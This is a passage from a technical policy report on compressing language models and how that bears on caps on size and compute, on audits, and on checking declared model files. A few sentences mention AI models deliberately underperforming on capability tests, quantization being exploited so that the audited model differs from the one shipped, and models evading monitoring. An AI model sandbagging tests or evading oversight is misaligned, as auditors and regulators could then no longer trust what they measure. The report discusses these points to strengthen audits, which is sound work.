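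*OPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2023) introduced GPTQ, the best-known method for this. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Suppose a layer has two weights worth 1.4 and 2.4 steps, where a step is the distance between neighbouring codes, and their inputs are always equal. Only the sum of the weights, 3.8, then affects the output. Plain rounding gives 1 and 2, a sum of 3. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 1, adds the lost 0.4 to the second to make 2.8, and rounds that to 3. The sum is now 4, which is much closer to 3.8, even though the second weight is further from its original value.

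In general, after rounding column q with error e_q, GPTQ changes every remaining column k by the rule that *CMPQ* (2026) sets out:

w_k ← w_k − e_q × [H⁻¹]_qk / [H⁻¹]_qq, with H = XXᵀ

The matrix H measures how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. For two inputs of equal average size and correlation r, GPTQ adjusts the second weight by r times the first one's rounding error to compensate. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the second weight doesn't change, and GPTQ gives the same result as plain rounding.

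GPTQ needs the trained model and some calibration text, and produces a file the same size as plain rounding would. It takes little compute because the text has to pass through the model only once (*G²PTQ*, 2026). In *UniComp*, a comparison of seven compression methods, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) needed ten minutes to apply it to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training a model to tolerate rounding

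Below four bits, rounding a finished model usually does too much damage, so developers have to train the model to tolerate rounding. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. At every step it rounds this copy to codes, reconstructs the weights from the codes, and measures how well the model performs with the reconstructed weights. It then has to work out how to change the full-precision copy. This is difficult because a tiny change in a weight normally leaves its code unchanged, so the calculated effect is zero.

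The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which calculates the effect at the reconstructed weights and applies the correction to the full-precision copy as if there had been no rounding. Corrections accumulate in that copy until a weight crosses the midpoint between two codes and its code changes. In the block above, the weight −0.07 is at −0.54 steps, and moving it to −0.49 would change its code from −1 to 0. After training, the developer ships the codes and scales and discards the full-precision copy.

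*QUASAR* (Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. The paper's own method, QUASAR, is a variant of QAT that also searches for better scales at every training step. The scores are averages over eight tests of reasoning, coding and long texts. The 16-bit original scored 68.4.

| Bits | Plain rounding | GPTQ | Standard QAT | QUASAR |
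|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 20.5 | 34.8 |

Each row compares versions of about the same size in bytes. Retraining barely helped at 4 bits. At 2 bits, only the retrained versions worked at all, and the best of them kept just half of the original model's score.

The result at 4 bits changes when developers also quantize the activations. On Qwen3.5 9B with weights and activations both at 4 bits, the GPTQ version scored 39.4 and the standard QAT version scored 52.6, compared with 60.9 for the original model. The GPTQ version often failed to finish long answers.

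QAT takes more computation per step than ordinary training because it adds rounding and, as *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) explains, still calculates corrections at high precision. But Counathe and colleagues needed only five hours to retrain Google's Gemma 4 E4B on about 600 million tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is on the order of 10^19 FLOP, far below the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for further training of an existing model. Google released its own 4-bit version of the same model without disclosing the data or compute it used.

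### Why low-bit weights may not save arithmetic

Quantizing only the weights does not reduce the number of operations, and it adds a step. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not All Bits Are Equal* that the software has to convert the quantized weights back to higher precision before multiplying them with the activations. Any gain in speed comes from moving fewer bytes out of memory.

That gain depends on how many requests the server handles together. Maskey and colleagues model the time for a matrix multiplication as the longer of its loading time and its arithmetic time. For Nvidia's L40S chip, they predict that 4.25-bit weights will be 3.8 times as fast as 16-bit weights for up to 111 simultaneous requests. The predicted speedup shrinks beyond that and disappears above 418, but in their measurements it was already gone at 256. Similarly, von Rad and colleagues found that GPTQ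 cut the waiting time for Llama 3.1 8B from 955 to 730 milliseconds but left the throughput of a busy server at about 41,500 tokens per second.

If a developer also quantizes the activations, the chip can multiply the low-precision numbers directly. SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method of this kind, raised throughput by a third in the same tests. It didn't change the number of multiplications, so it would help a model meet a limit that discounts low-precision operations, as the MicroNet rules did, but not one that counts every operation equally.

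### Pruning

The simplest pruning rule removes the weights closest to zero. Pruning half of the block above would leave 0, −0.53, 0.90 and 0. Better methods also use calibration data to estimate how much each weight affects the output.

Pruning that leaves zeros scattered among a model's weights doesn't by itself save memory or computation. In *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models*, Nema, Kadiyala and Krishnamurthy (2026) pruned 30 or 50 percent of the weights in four models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. On an ordinary processor, the pruned models took exactly as much memory and time as the originals, because the software still stored the zeros and multiplied by them. A developer has to use a sparse file format to save bytes, and software that skips zeros to save operations.

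A common compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. Recent Nvidia chips can use this pattern to run faster. Von Rad and colleagues found that it raised throughput from 41,498 to 71,194 tokens per second, while scattered pruning reached 42,337. The files they measured were still as large as the original. A format that stored only the remaining weights, each with a 2-bit position, would take 9 bits per original weight instead of 16.

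Heavy pruning badly damages a model, but a little training can repair much of the damage. When Nema and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 11.8 to 920.6. They then spent two minutes training small add-on matrices with about 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model. This lowered perplexity to 24.3, still about twice the original. Any count of the model's size should include the add-ons. A developer could merge them into the main matrices, but that would fill in the zeros left by pruning.

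The order of the steps can also matter. Nema and colleagues quantized 16 models to 4 bits and then pruned them, and all 16 became unusable, but pruning before quantizing gave working models. They argue that 4-bit weights contain too little information to survive pruning, which seems doubtful because the reverse order leaves just as few bits. The cause may be a software problem. In the 4-bit format they used, the code 0 stands for the most negative value in a block, so a tool that prunes by writing zeros into the codes would turn the pruned weights into large negative ones instead of removing them. Their 8-bit models, where the code 0 does mean zero, all survived.

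Removing whole structures, such as attention heads, matrix columns or layers, avoids the problem of stored zeros. It leaves a smaller ordinary model that takes up fewer bytes, needs fewer operations per token and runs on any hardware. However, it does more damage than zeroing individual weights, and developers nearly always retrain the model afterwards. For a 2025 speed test, AMD removed some of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, quantized the rest and fine-tuned the result, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf*.

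### Low-rank factorization

A weight matrix with m rows and n columns contains mn numbers. Low-rank factorization replaces it with the product of an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix, which together contain k(m + n) numbers, fewer than mn if k is small enough. In an example from *AA-SVD* (2026), a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at k = 512 shrinks from 16.8 million parameters to 4.2 million. The number of operations falls by the same factor, because the model multiplies its input by the two thin matrices in turn and never rebuilds the large one.

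The method therefore helps with limits on bytes, memory and operations, and *SigmaScale* (2026) notes that it needs no special hardware and can be combined with quantization. However, the method saves nothing unless k is small. At k = 2,048, half the width of the matrix in the example, the two factors contain exactly as many numbers as the original. The standard singular value decomposition finds the closest approximation for any k, but at a small k even that approximation is poor unless the matrix has a few dominant patterns.

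Newer models are harder to factorize. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) reports that leading low-rank methods do worse on models such as Llama 3, in which several attention heads share keys and values. Some matrices in these models are already narrow. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the key and value matrices are 4,096 × 1,024, so factorizing them saves space only if the rank k is below 820.

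### Distillation

In distillation, the smaller model is called the student and the larger one the teacher. For every position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and training changes the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student learns more from this than from the text alone, because the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens would have been reasonable. The student may be a new model or a pruned copy of the teacher.

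A student model can meet any limit because the developer chooses its size, but training it takes a lot of compute. Von Rad and colleagues examined two Minitron models, which Nvidia made by cutting Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size and distilling from the original. They estimate that each took 120 to 140 hours on hardware with 20,480 GB of chip memory in total. If each chip had 80 GB, that would be 256 chips and more than 30,000 chip-hours per model.

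Distillation also needs plenty of varied text. Cheng and colleagues trained three small Gemma models on about 200,000 tokens from a teacher. When the training data was the same text repeated about twelve times, all three models got worse at answering questions, and the largest declined most. When the data contained nine times as much distinct text but the same total number of tokens, all three improved on the main test, though not on two other sets of questions. The training runs were very small, so the numbers probably don't apply to a project of Minitron's size.

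Light repairs may not require a teacher model. In Nema and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on text restored pruned models about as well as distillation did.

### Shared weights and lossless coding

A model can save space by using the same stored numbers in more than one place. Many small models use one table both to turn input tokens into numbers and to score possible next tokens. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a phone model that quantization-aware training shrank from 2.2 GB to 590 MB. A second version, for accelerator chips whose software does not support the shared table, takes 720 MB. This is 22 percent more, so an auditor cannot use the size of one version to certify the other.

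Developers can also reuse whole layers. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026), an analysis of a contest with a 16 MB limit, describes this as extra depth that adds no bytes but requires one more pass through the layers per repetition. Developers normally have to decide before training whether to share layers, because a finished model's layers differ too much for one to replace another.

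Lossless coding shrinks the file without changing any weight, as a zip program does. The common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, seven for the digits and eight for the exponent, which sets a number's rough size. Most weights are similar in size, so a few exponents occur very often. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and that an exponent carries about 2.6 bits of information. The theoretical minimum is therefore 1 + 7 + 2.6 = 10.6 bits per weight, or 66 percent of the original size, a figure that *ZipServ* (2026) also gives. Huffman coding, which gives the most common values the shortest codes, comes close to this minimum.

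Lossless coding is the safest way to meet a limit on stored bytes because it leaves the model's answers exactly the same. It lowers peak memory only if the software decodes the weights piece by piece as the model runs, which takes time. *Huff-LLM* (2025) mentions an earlier scheme that saved 33 percent of the bytes but slowed the model by 33 percent. Lossless coding also saves less once a model is quantized, because well-chosen scales spread the weights more evenly over the codes. *EntroLLM* (2025) avoids this by setting scales for whole tensors instead of small blocks, which makes some codes much more common than others.

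### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts routing reduces the operations per token but not the size of the file. Nobody knows in advance which experts the router will pick, so the computer needs access to all of them. Developers build routing into a model before they train it.

Deleting experts can shrink a finished mixture-of-experts model. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) removed half of the 256 experts in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping those that contributed most when the model processed mainly programming text. This reduced the model from 36 billion parameters to 19 billion. The model still used eight experts per token, so the arithmetic per token hardly changed and it generated text no faster. It solved 89.6 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval+, compared with 89.0 percent before, but its score on another set, MBPP+, fell from 77.2 to 72.8 percent.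 Its perplexity on general conversation more than doubled.

The choice of which experts to keep matters a great deal. When Jha kept a random half instead, the model solved 31 percent of the HumanEval+ problems, even though its perplexity on code was better than the original's. Perplexity, which much pruning research relies on, can therefore be badly misleading about pruned models. The rule that worked best on Qwen was clearly worse than another rule on Google's Gemma 4, so a rule that works on one model family may fail on another.

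### Comparisons at equal size and equal compute

Von Rad and colleagues measured several compression methods on Llama 3.1 8B, so the methods can be compared directly. GSM8K is a test of school-level mathematics problems. The file sizes appear to be in GiB, since the original model's 8.03 billion parameters take 14.96 GiB at 16 bits.

| Version | File | FLOP per pass | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
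| Original, 16-bit | 14.96 | 1.92 × 10^12 | 76.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 5.40 | 1.92 × 10^12 | 71.6 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.50 | 1.92 × 10^12 | 73.1 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 14.96 | 1.92 × 10^12 | 19.5 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 8.46 | 1.03 × 10^12 | 30.0 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 8.50 | 1.05 × 10^12 | 51.6 |

Quantization works better under a size limit of 9 GiB, where SmoothQuant scores 21 points more than the better Minitron model with a file of the same size. Only the two Minitron models meet a limit of 1.1 × 10^12 operations per pass. They are nearly identical in size and operations, yet one scores 22 points more than the other, so neither measure is a good guide to what a compressed model can do.

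The case for pruning over quantization is rather weak, even when the size limit is very tight. Jha compared the Qwen model with half its experts removed against the full model at lower precision. At 17 GB and above, the full model fit at 3 bits and did at least as well as the pruned one, and significantly better on MBPP+. At about 13 GB, the full model had to drop to 2 bits and solved 84.8 percent of HumanEval+, while the pruned model at 5 bits solved 91.5 percent. But a better 2-bit format raised the full model's score to 89.6 percent, and with only 164 problems, the remaining difference is too small to show which model is better. When Jha let each model correct its failures once, the 2-bit model also caught up with an 8-bit version almost three times its size.

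A fixed number of bytes can also hold a larger model trained at lower precision. Maskey and colleagues trained three models, each with about 7.8 GB of weights, on the same 150 billion tokens. The operations per token below follow from the parameter counts. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| | 4B at 16 bits | 12B at 4 bits | 31B at 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
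| GSM8K | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |
| Operations per token | 8 × 10^9 | 24 × 10^9 | 62 × 10^9 |

The low-bit models do better on every test. But one does three times as much arithmetic per token as the 16-bit model, the other does nearly eight times as much, and their training took correspondingly more computation. If a regulator limited only bytes, developers would have a reason to build models like the third one, which would increase inference compute.

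In other experiments, the best precision was higher. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with a fixed amount of memory for weights and KV cache together. On the AIME mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although their weights take up about the same space. On science questions that depend more on knowledge, 4 bits was generally best. In the 16 MB contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed, 6 bits per weight seemed to make the best use of the space, although their method shows only which choices were associated with good scores.

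These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues rounded finished models and tested them on long calculations, in which small errors can build up, whereas Maskey and colleagues included rounding almost from the start of training. The contest limited training to ten minutes. It seems safe to conclude that 16 bits per weight is wasteful under a size limit, but the best number of bits depends on the task and on how much retraining the developer can do.

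### A 4-bit model entered in an energy challenge

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model for Indian languages, with about 32 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active. A developer compressed it for a low-energy inference challenge and described the result on Hugging Face's *Sarvam-30B* page. The developer used GPTQ to quantize the experts, the attention matrices and the large output matrix to 4-bit codes in blocks of 128, but kept the router at 32 bits because quantizing it disrupted the choice of experts and ruined the model. Calibration covered every expert, including those the calibration text would rarely have activated.

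The file shrank from about 64 GB to about 17 GB. The 17 GB figure is probably in binary units and the 64 GB figure in decimal, because a model with most weights at 4.125 bits and the input table at 16 should take up 18.1 GB, or 16.9 GiB. The graphics chip's energy use fell to about 41 percent of the original's according to one part of the description, and about 45 percent according to another. The developer attributes the saving to reading a quarter as many bytes per token. The number of operations stayed at about 4.8 billion per token, assuming two per active parameter.

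On the developer's own tests, the compressed model kept about 97 percent of the original's average score. Its score rose from 86 to 87 percent on mathematics and fell from 72 to 67 percent on medical questions. Each test had only about 100 questions, so the standard error of a single score is four or five points. These results therefore rule out a severe loss of performance but not a moderate one.

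This entry would help a developer meet a limit on bytes, memory or energy, but not one on FLOP. The table shows which quantities each method changes.

| Method | Stored bytes | Peak memory | Operations per token | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized weights (plain rounding, GPTQ) | About 27% of 16-bit size at 4 bits | Weights shrink, KV cache does not | Same | No |
| Quantized weights and activations | As above | Weights and activations shrink | Same number, each cheaper | Often, at 4 bits |
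| Quantization-aware training | Usable at 3 bits, sometimes fewer | Weights shrink | Same | Yes |
| Scattered pruning | Same, unless in a sparse format | Same, unless in a sparse format | Same, unless software skips zeros | Usually, if half the weights go |
| Removing layers or other structures | Fall | Falls | Fall | Nearly always |
| Removing experts | Fall | Falls | Almost the same | If more than about half go |
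| Low-rank factorization | Fall if k is small | Falls | Fall | Often |
| Distillation | Depend on the student | Depends on the student | Depend on the student | Yes, a great deal |
| Shared weights | Fall | Falls if the software supports sharing | Same, or more with repeated layers | Yes, usually from the start |
| Lossless coding | About 70% of 16-bit size | Falls only with piecewise decoding | Same, plus decoding | No |
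| Mixture-of-experts routing | Same | Same | Fall | Part of the original training |

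## What a compressed model can still do

An auditor could certify that the compressed Sarvam-30B takes up 17 GB without learning whether it still behaves like the 64 GB original, or how much a 17 GB model can do, which changes from year to year. A regulator who hopes to restrict what models can do by limiting their size needs to know both.

### How an average hides changed answers

Developers usually report the effect of compression as a change in average accuracy. That average can stay level while many answers change, because the compressed model gets some questions wrong that it used to get right, and the reverse. Suppose that a 16-bit model and its 4-bit version take the same test of 1,000 questions. (The numbers are invented.)

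| | Questions | Right at 16 bits | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 740 | 42 | 54 | 752 |
| Swahili | 100 | 60 | 18 | 4 | 46 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 60 | 58 | 798 |

The score fell from 80.0 to 79.8 percent, a difference much smaller than its standard error of about 1.1 points. Yet 118 answers changed between right and wrong, and the Swahili score fell from 60 to 46 percent. An auditor has to compare the two versions question by question to see these changes.

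Compression changes a model's answer when its top two candidates are nearly tied and a small numerical error reverses their order. This can correct a wrong answer as easily as it can spoil a right one, so gains and losses tend to cancel. Compression can also change a model's confidence without affecting its accuracy score. If the probability it gives the right answer drops from 90 to 55 percent, it still picks that answer. An accuracy test therefore can't show whether a compressed model is still well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90 percent of the time when it is 90 percent sure.

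*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how easily small numerical errors change what a model does. It compared two ways of running each model that should be equivalent, reusing stored results for text the model had already processed and recomputing them. On 80 tasks with many tool calls, repeated with ten different server histories, the two runs of Qwen2.5 7B diverged in 37.4 percent of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5 percent at 4 bits. On school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in accuracy.

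Most of the extra instability at 4 bits came from the low-precision routines rather than the rounded weights. When the researchers ran the same 4-bit weights through 16-bit routines, the runs diverged about as often as those of the 16-bit model. An auditor who tests a file with different software from the provider's may therefore see different answers.

Rath and Maliakkal, cited in Ferrara's *QuantiBias* (2026), found that 3-bit quantization made 6 to 21 percent of previously unbiased answers stereotypical. Hua and colleagues, also cited there, found that such changes often cancel out in the average, hiding large swings for particular social groups.

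### Ferrara's argument about audits

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that audits often test the wrong model, because developers evaluate a model at full precision, compress it for release and rarely check it again. The usual short safety tests check whether the model refuses a harmful request or picks the unbiased option from a list. Ferrara reports that compressed models pass these tests but put stereotypes into about a quarter of their answers to open questions. Ferrara wants evaluations to state the precision and configuration of the model tested, and to include open-ended answers in several languages.

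The one-quarter figure is weak evidence about compression. It comes from the first version of *QuantiBias*, in which an independent judge model found stereotypes in 23.8 percent of answers from the 4-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B and 26.6 percent from the 1-bit version. If the rate is nearly the same at every precision, the main problem is with the test, not the compression. Ferrara calls the increase with compression provisional.

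The essay also says that labels such as "4-bit" understate how much a model has been compressed by a factor of 3 to 14, which looks like a mistake. In *QuantiBias*, the labels overstate the compression, and by a smaller factor. A version labelled 2-bit, for example, stores 2.79 bits per weight because some parts of it keep a higher precision. The factor of 3 to 14 seems to be the compression itself, since 16 bits is 3.1 times the 5.235 bits of the "4-bit" version and 14.2 times the 1.128 bits of the "1-bit" version.

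A revised version of *QuantiBias* tests the argument better. Ferrara gave several versions of Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B the openings of 160 articles that express a stereotype, and asked for five continuations of each. Claude and Gemini then labelled each continuation as rebutting the stereotype, endorsing it or doing neither. Down to 4.0 bits per weight, the share of rebuttals stayed within about four points of the original model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every version tested. The table gives the changes from full precision in percentage points, with Claude as the judge.

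| Version | Bits per weight | Endorsements | Largest reported change in a short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.79 | −0.1 | None of note |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2.27 | +0.3 | −20.0, unbiased multiple-choice answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.22 | +16.9 | −5.7, refusals of harmful requests |
| Bonsai 27B, trained from Qwen at 1 bit | 1.13 | +20.4 | −7.7, unbiased multiple-choice answers |

The two Qwen versions did not endorse more stereotypes, but a quarter of one version's answers and half of the other's just repeated the opening. Gemma's increase falls to 5.0 points when Gemini is the judge. Only the 1-bit model's increase is large under both judges, and it is a special case because its developer trained it at one bit instead of rounding a finished model. One annotator checked 80 of the answers by hand.

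These results agree with the studies that find little loss from quantization. Counathe and colleagues' best 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B scored 2.3 points below the original, while their 2-bit versions lost at least half its score. In Ferrara's first version, Qwen's exam results held at 2.79 bits and fell from 95.2 to 87.7 percent only at 1.13 bits, so rounding apparently does less harm to a larger model whose sensitive parts are kept at higher precision. The older evaluation is probably a fair guide to the average behaviour of a carefully made 4-bit model, but it isn't a fair guide below 3 bits. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, and finding no change larger than three points at 4 bits does not prove that the versions are equivalent.

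Short tests can also miss damage to long answers. The 2.22-bit Gemma kept a perfect score on the multiple-choice questions, but it hit the length limit in 23 percent of its articles, often because it repeated itself. Long inputs need a separate test too. Counathe and colleagues average long-input scores with reasoning and coding scores, so a loss confined to long inputs could be hidden, as the Swahili loss was in the example.

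Refusals held up better in Ferrara's tests, where Qwen refused at least 98 percent of 150 harmful requests at each precision tested. But Ferrara also cites Kharinaev and colleagues, who found weaker alignment across 66 quantized models, and Al Hakim and colleagues, who found the worst damage outside English. *QuantiBias* can't settle whether the damage is worse outside English, because its eight languages are all widely spoken and its prompts differ from one language to the next.

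There are still good reasons to audit the shipped 4-bit version. Ferrara reports that Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can exploit quantization so that the model a user evaluates differs from the one the user then runs. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could presumably do the same. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice an unintentional mismatch. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examined the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies, and none of it let a reader trace a published safety evaluation to the system in use.

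### Ability per parameter

The second question is whether a fixed limit also fixes what models under it can do. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) compared 80 models of different sizes on text published too recently for most of them to have been trained on it. The July 2026 test has 7,000 samples in 14 categories. It uses base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

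The score is the number of bits needed to encode a text using the model's predictions, as a percentage of the text's original size. A good predictor needs fewer bits, so lower is better. Tan and colleagues call this the compression rate, but it refers to the text's compression rather than the model's. The score tracks ability on tasks fairly well. Models with lower scores on technical text nearly always did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (a rank correlation of −0.88).

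Across all 80 models, the score follows the curve

score ≈ 3.2 × P^(−0.29) + 5.33

where P is the number of parameters in billions. This formula accounts for 91.5 percent of the variation, which makes size look like an excellent proxy. But the models range from half a billion parameters or fewer to 36 billion, and much of the fit comes from that wide range. The formula's typical error is 0.29 points, while doubling a model from 8 to 16 billion parameters improves the predicted score by only 0.32. A well-trained model can therefore match an average one of nearly twice its size.

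Newer models can do much better than that. Qwen3.5 4B, from 2026, has a third of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 13B, from 2023, but a better overall score.

| | Llama 2 13B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 13.0 | 4.2 | 34.7 |
| English news | 7.99 | 9.05 | 8.25 |
| English encyclopedia | 7.71 | 8.49 | 7.61 |
| Mathematics papers | 7.07 | 6.41 | 5.78 |
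| Python code | 5.62 | 4.83 | 4.24 |
| Average of 14 categories | 7.23 | 6.98 | 6.24 |

The smaller model outperforms the larger one in all ten science and code categories but does worse in all four general text categories. The likely reason is that facts about the world take up space in a model, whereas better training data can improve technical skill at any size. If so, a size cap restricts general knowledge more reliably than technical ability. This is a problem for regulators, because the main worries about dangerous models concern science and code.

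The third model in the table is a mixture of experts with about three billion active parameters. It does less arithmetic per token than the 4-billion-parameter model and predicts text much better, so it would do very well under a cap on operations per token. But a cap of 20 billion total parameters would exclude it.

Small models also lose more performance in languages other than English. Between the 9-billion and 0.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, the score worsens by 28 percent on English encyclopedia articles and by 39 percent on articles in other languages. These are separate models of different sizes, not compressed copies of one model, but a developer who distils a large model into a small one should expect a similar pattern.

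### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

Training efficiency is how little computation developers need to produce a model of a given ability, and inference efficiency is how little computation the model uses to give an answer of a given quality. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a developer who trains a small model on far more text than usual uses more computation for training but less for each answer.

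The best-known recent estimate concerns training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the members of each generation were trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

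That figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave 5, 4 and 20 when used separately, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The figure is higher than the older estimate of three and lower than MIRI's 16 to 60. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total, so better algorithms would account for a little over half of the progress. With training compute held fixed, a step as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about two years.

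Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train supports the same conclusion. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to fast algorithmic progress. backslashN quotes a passage stating that many of the models "used considerably less".

Neither finding shows how quickly inference becomes more efficient, so the sixfold figure shouldn't be applied to a cap on size or inference compute. Ho and colleagues even left out distilled models, because the teacher's computation would confuse the estimate. The size-class results allow a rough comparison. In the July 2026 test, models of 4.2 and 2.9 billion parameters beat the overall score of Llama 2 13B, which came out three years earlier. Size and operations per token therefore fell about 1.5-fold a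 year. That rate is far below sixfold, though it comes from only two hand-picked pairs, too few to establish a trend, and from a test of base models, which leaves out everything developers add in later training.

The growth figures for agentic inference in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* imply that each unit of computing capacity did about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. This ratio measures the hardware's throughput, not the models' capability.

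### Longer reasoning and outside tools

A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. It performs a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't solve a long problem in one pass. If it first writes out intermediate results, it can use them in later passes, and it may detect a mistake and start again. GPT-OSS 120B nearly doubled its AIME score this way with the same weights. Reasoning of this kind has driven much recent progress. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model.

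Distilling a model makes longer reasoning cheaper, because each token takes fewer operations, and a size cap does nothing to prevent this.

Reasoning can improve a model's behaviour as well as its scores, though not reliably. In the revised *QuantiBias*, Qwen's endorsement of stereotypes fell by 9.5 to 15.1 points when it reasoned before answering requests for advice, stories and posts. Gemma's fell by at most 1.8 points.

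Tools add abilities that the model lacks. The model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the server adds the result to the text before the model continues. A calculator can multiply two 12-digit numbers exactly, and a search engine can supply facts that a small file has no room for. Qwen3.5 4B fell behind on such facts. Outside feedback can also make up for heavy compression, as it did when Jha let the 2-bit model correct its failed programs.

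A cap on operations per answer would restrict long reasoning, but it would restrict tool use only if it also counted the operations that outside programs run.

### Should a limit apply to size, compute or capability?

Supporters of compute and size caps don't claim that these measure danger. Lifland and colleagues describe compute rules as quantitative and verifiable, and add that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all frontier companies equally, so that a government could not use it to punish one it dislikes. Caps are also harder to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a capability test, but can't make a file smaller by having the model pretend. (Lifland and colleagues think that auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance, for instance by training the model further on the tested tasks.)

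The case against caps is that the models under them keep improving. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, even though it expects the change to affect it more than most competitors. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider capability. backslashN argues that international agreements that monitor only large clusters have a deeper problem, because if a dangerous model needs little computation, someone could train it on unmonitored hardware.

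Pretraining loss is a possible compromise because it measures some of what a model has learned. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commenter from the evaluation group METR calls it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. But it doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards successful answers, which may carry its own risks. A limit on size alone would similarly encourage them to rely on long reasoning and tools.

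Measuring capability directly avoids these substitutions, but the result depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores vary with the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of inference compute, and that tests often differ from real use in all three. A single index also hides differences between models. Claude models did better at programming than their position on Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, and worse on a test with images.

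Radar Digital describes Anthropic's answer as combining several measurements: what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's AI development it carries out. Lifland and colleagues would set simple rules for how companies divide up their compute and adjust them as measured capabilities change. A similar approach seems right for caps on size and inference compute. Inspectors can enforce a fixed limit on bytes or operations from day to day, while periodic tests of the best models under the cap show when to lower it. The testers would have to let the models use as much reasoning and as many tools as the rules permit, because developers will do the same.

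## Checking a model file against its declaration

To enforce a limit on bytes, an auditor starts with the files a developer submits. The developer also submits a declaration, which lists the files and gives the parameter count, number formats and total size. If the declaration names the original model and describes how it was compressed, the auditor can check those claims too, but only by repeating the compression.

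### Listing the components

The auditor first lists everything the model needs to run. Most downloadable models come as either safetensors or GGUF files. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a safetensors file contains a short header and raw numbers, with no executable content. The program code, settings and tokenizer are therefore in other files, which the auditor has to ask for. A GGUF file, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can also hold the tokenizer and the chat template, a text pattern that marks which words come from the user and which from the model.

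The copy of the GGUF specification that Debian distributes says a model should need no external files. But it also lets developers split a model into numbered parts and has a separate file type for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model. The auditor has to find and count all of these files.

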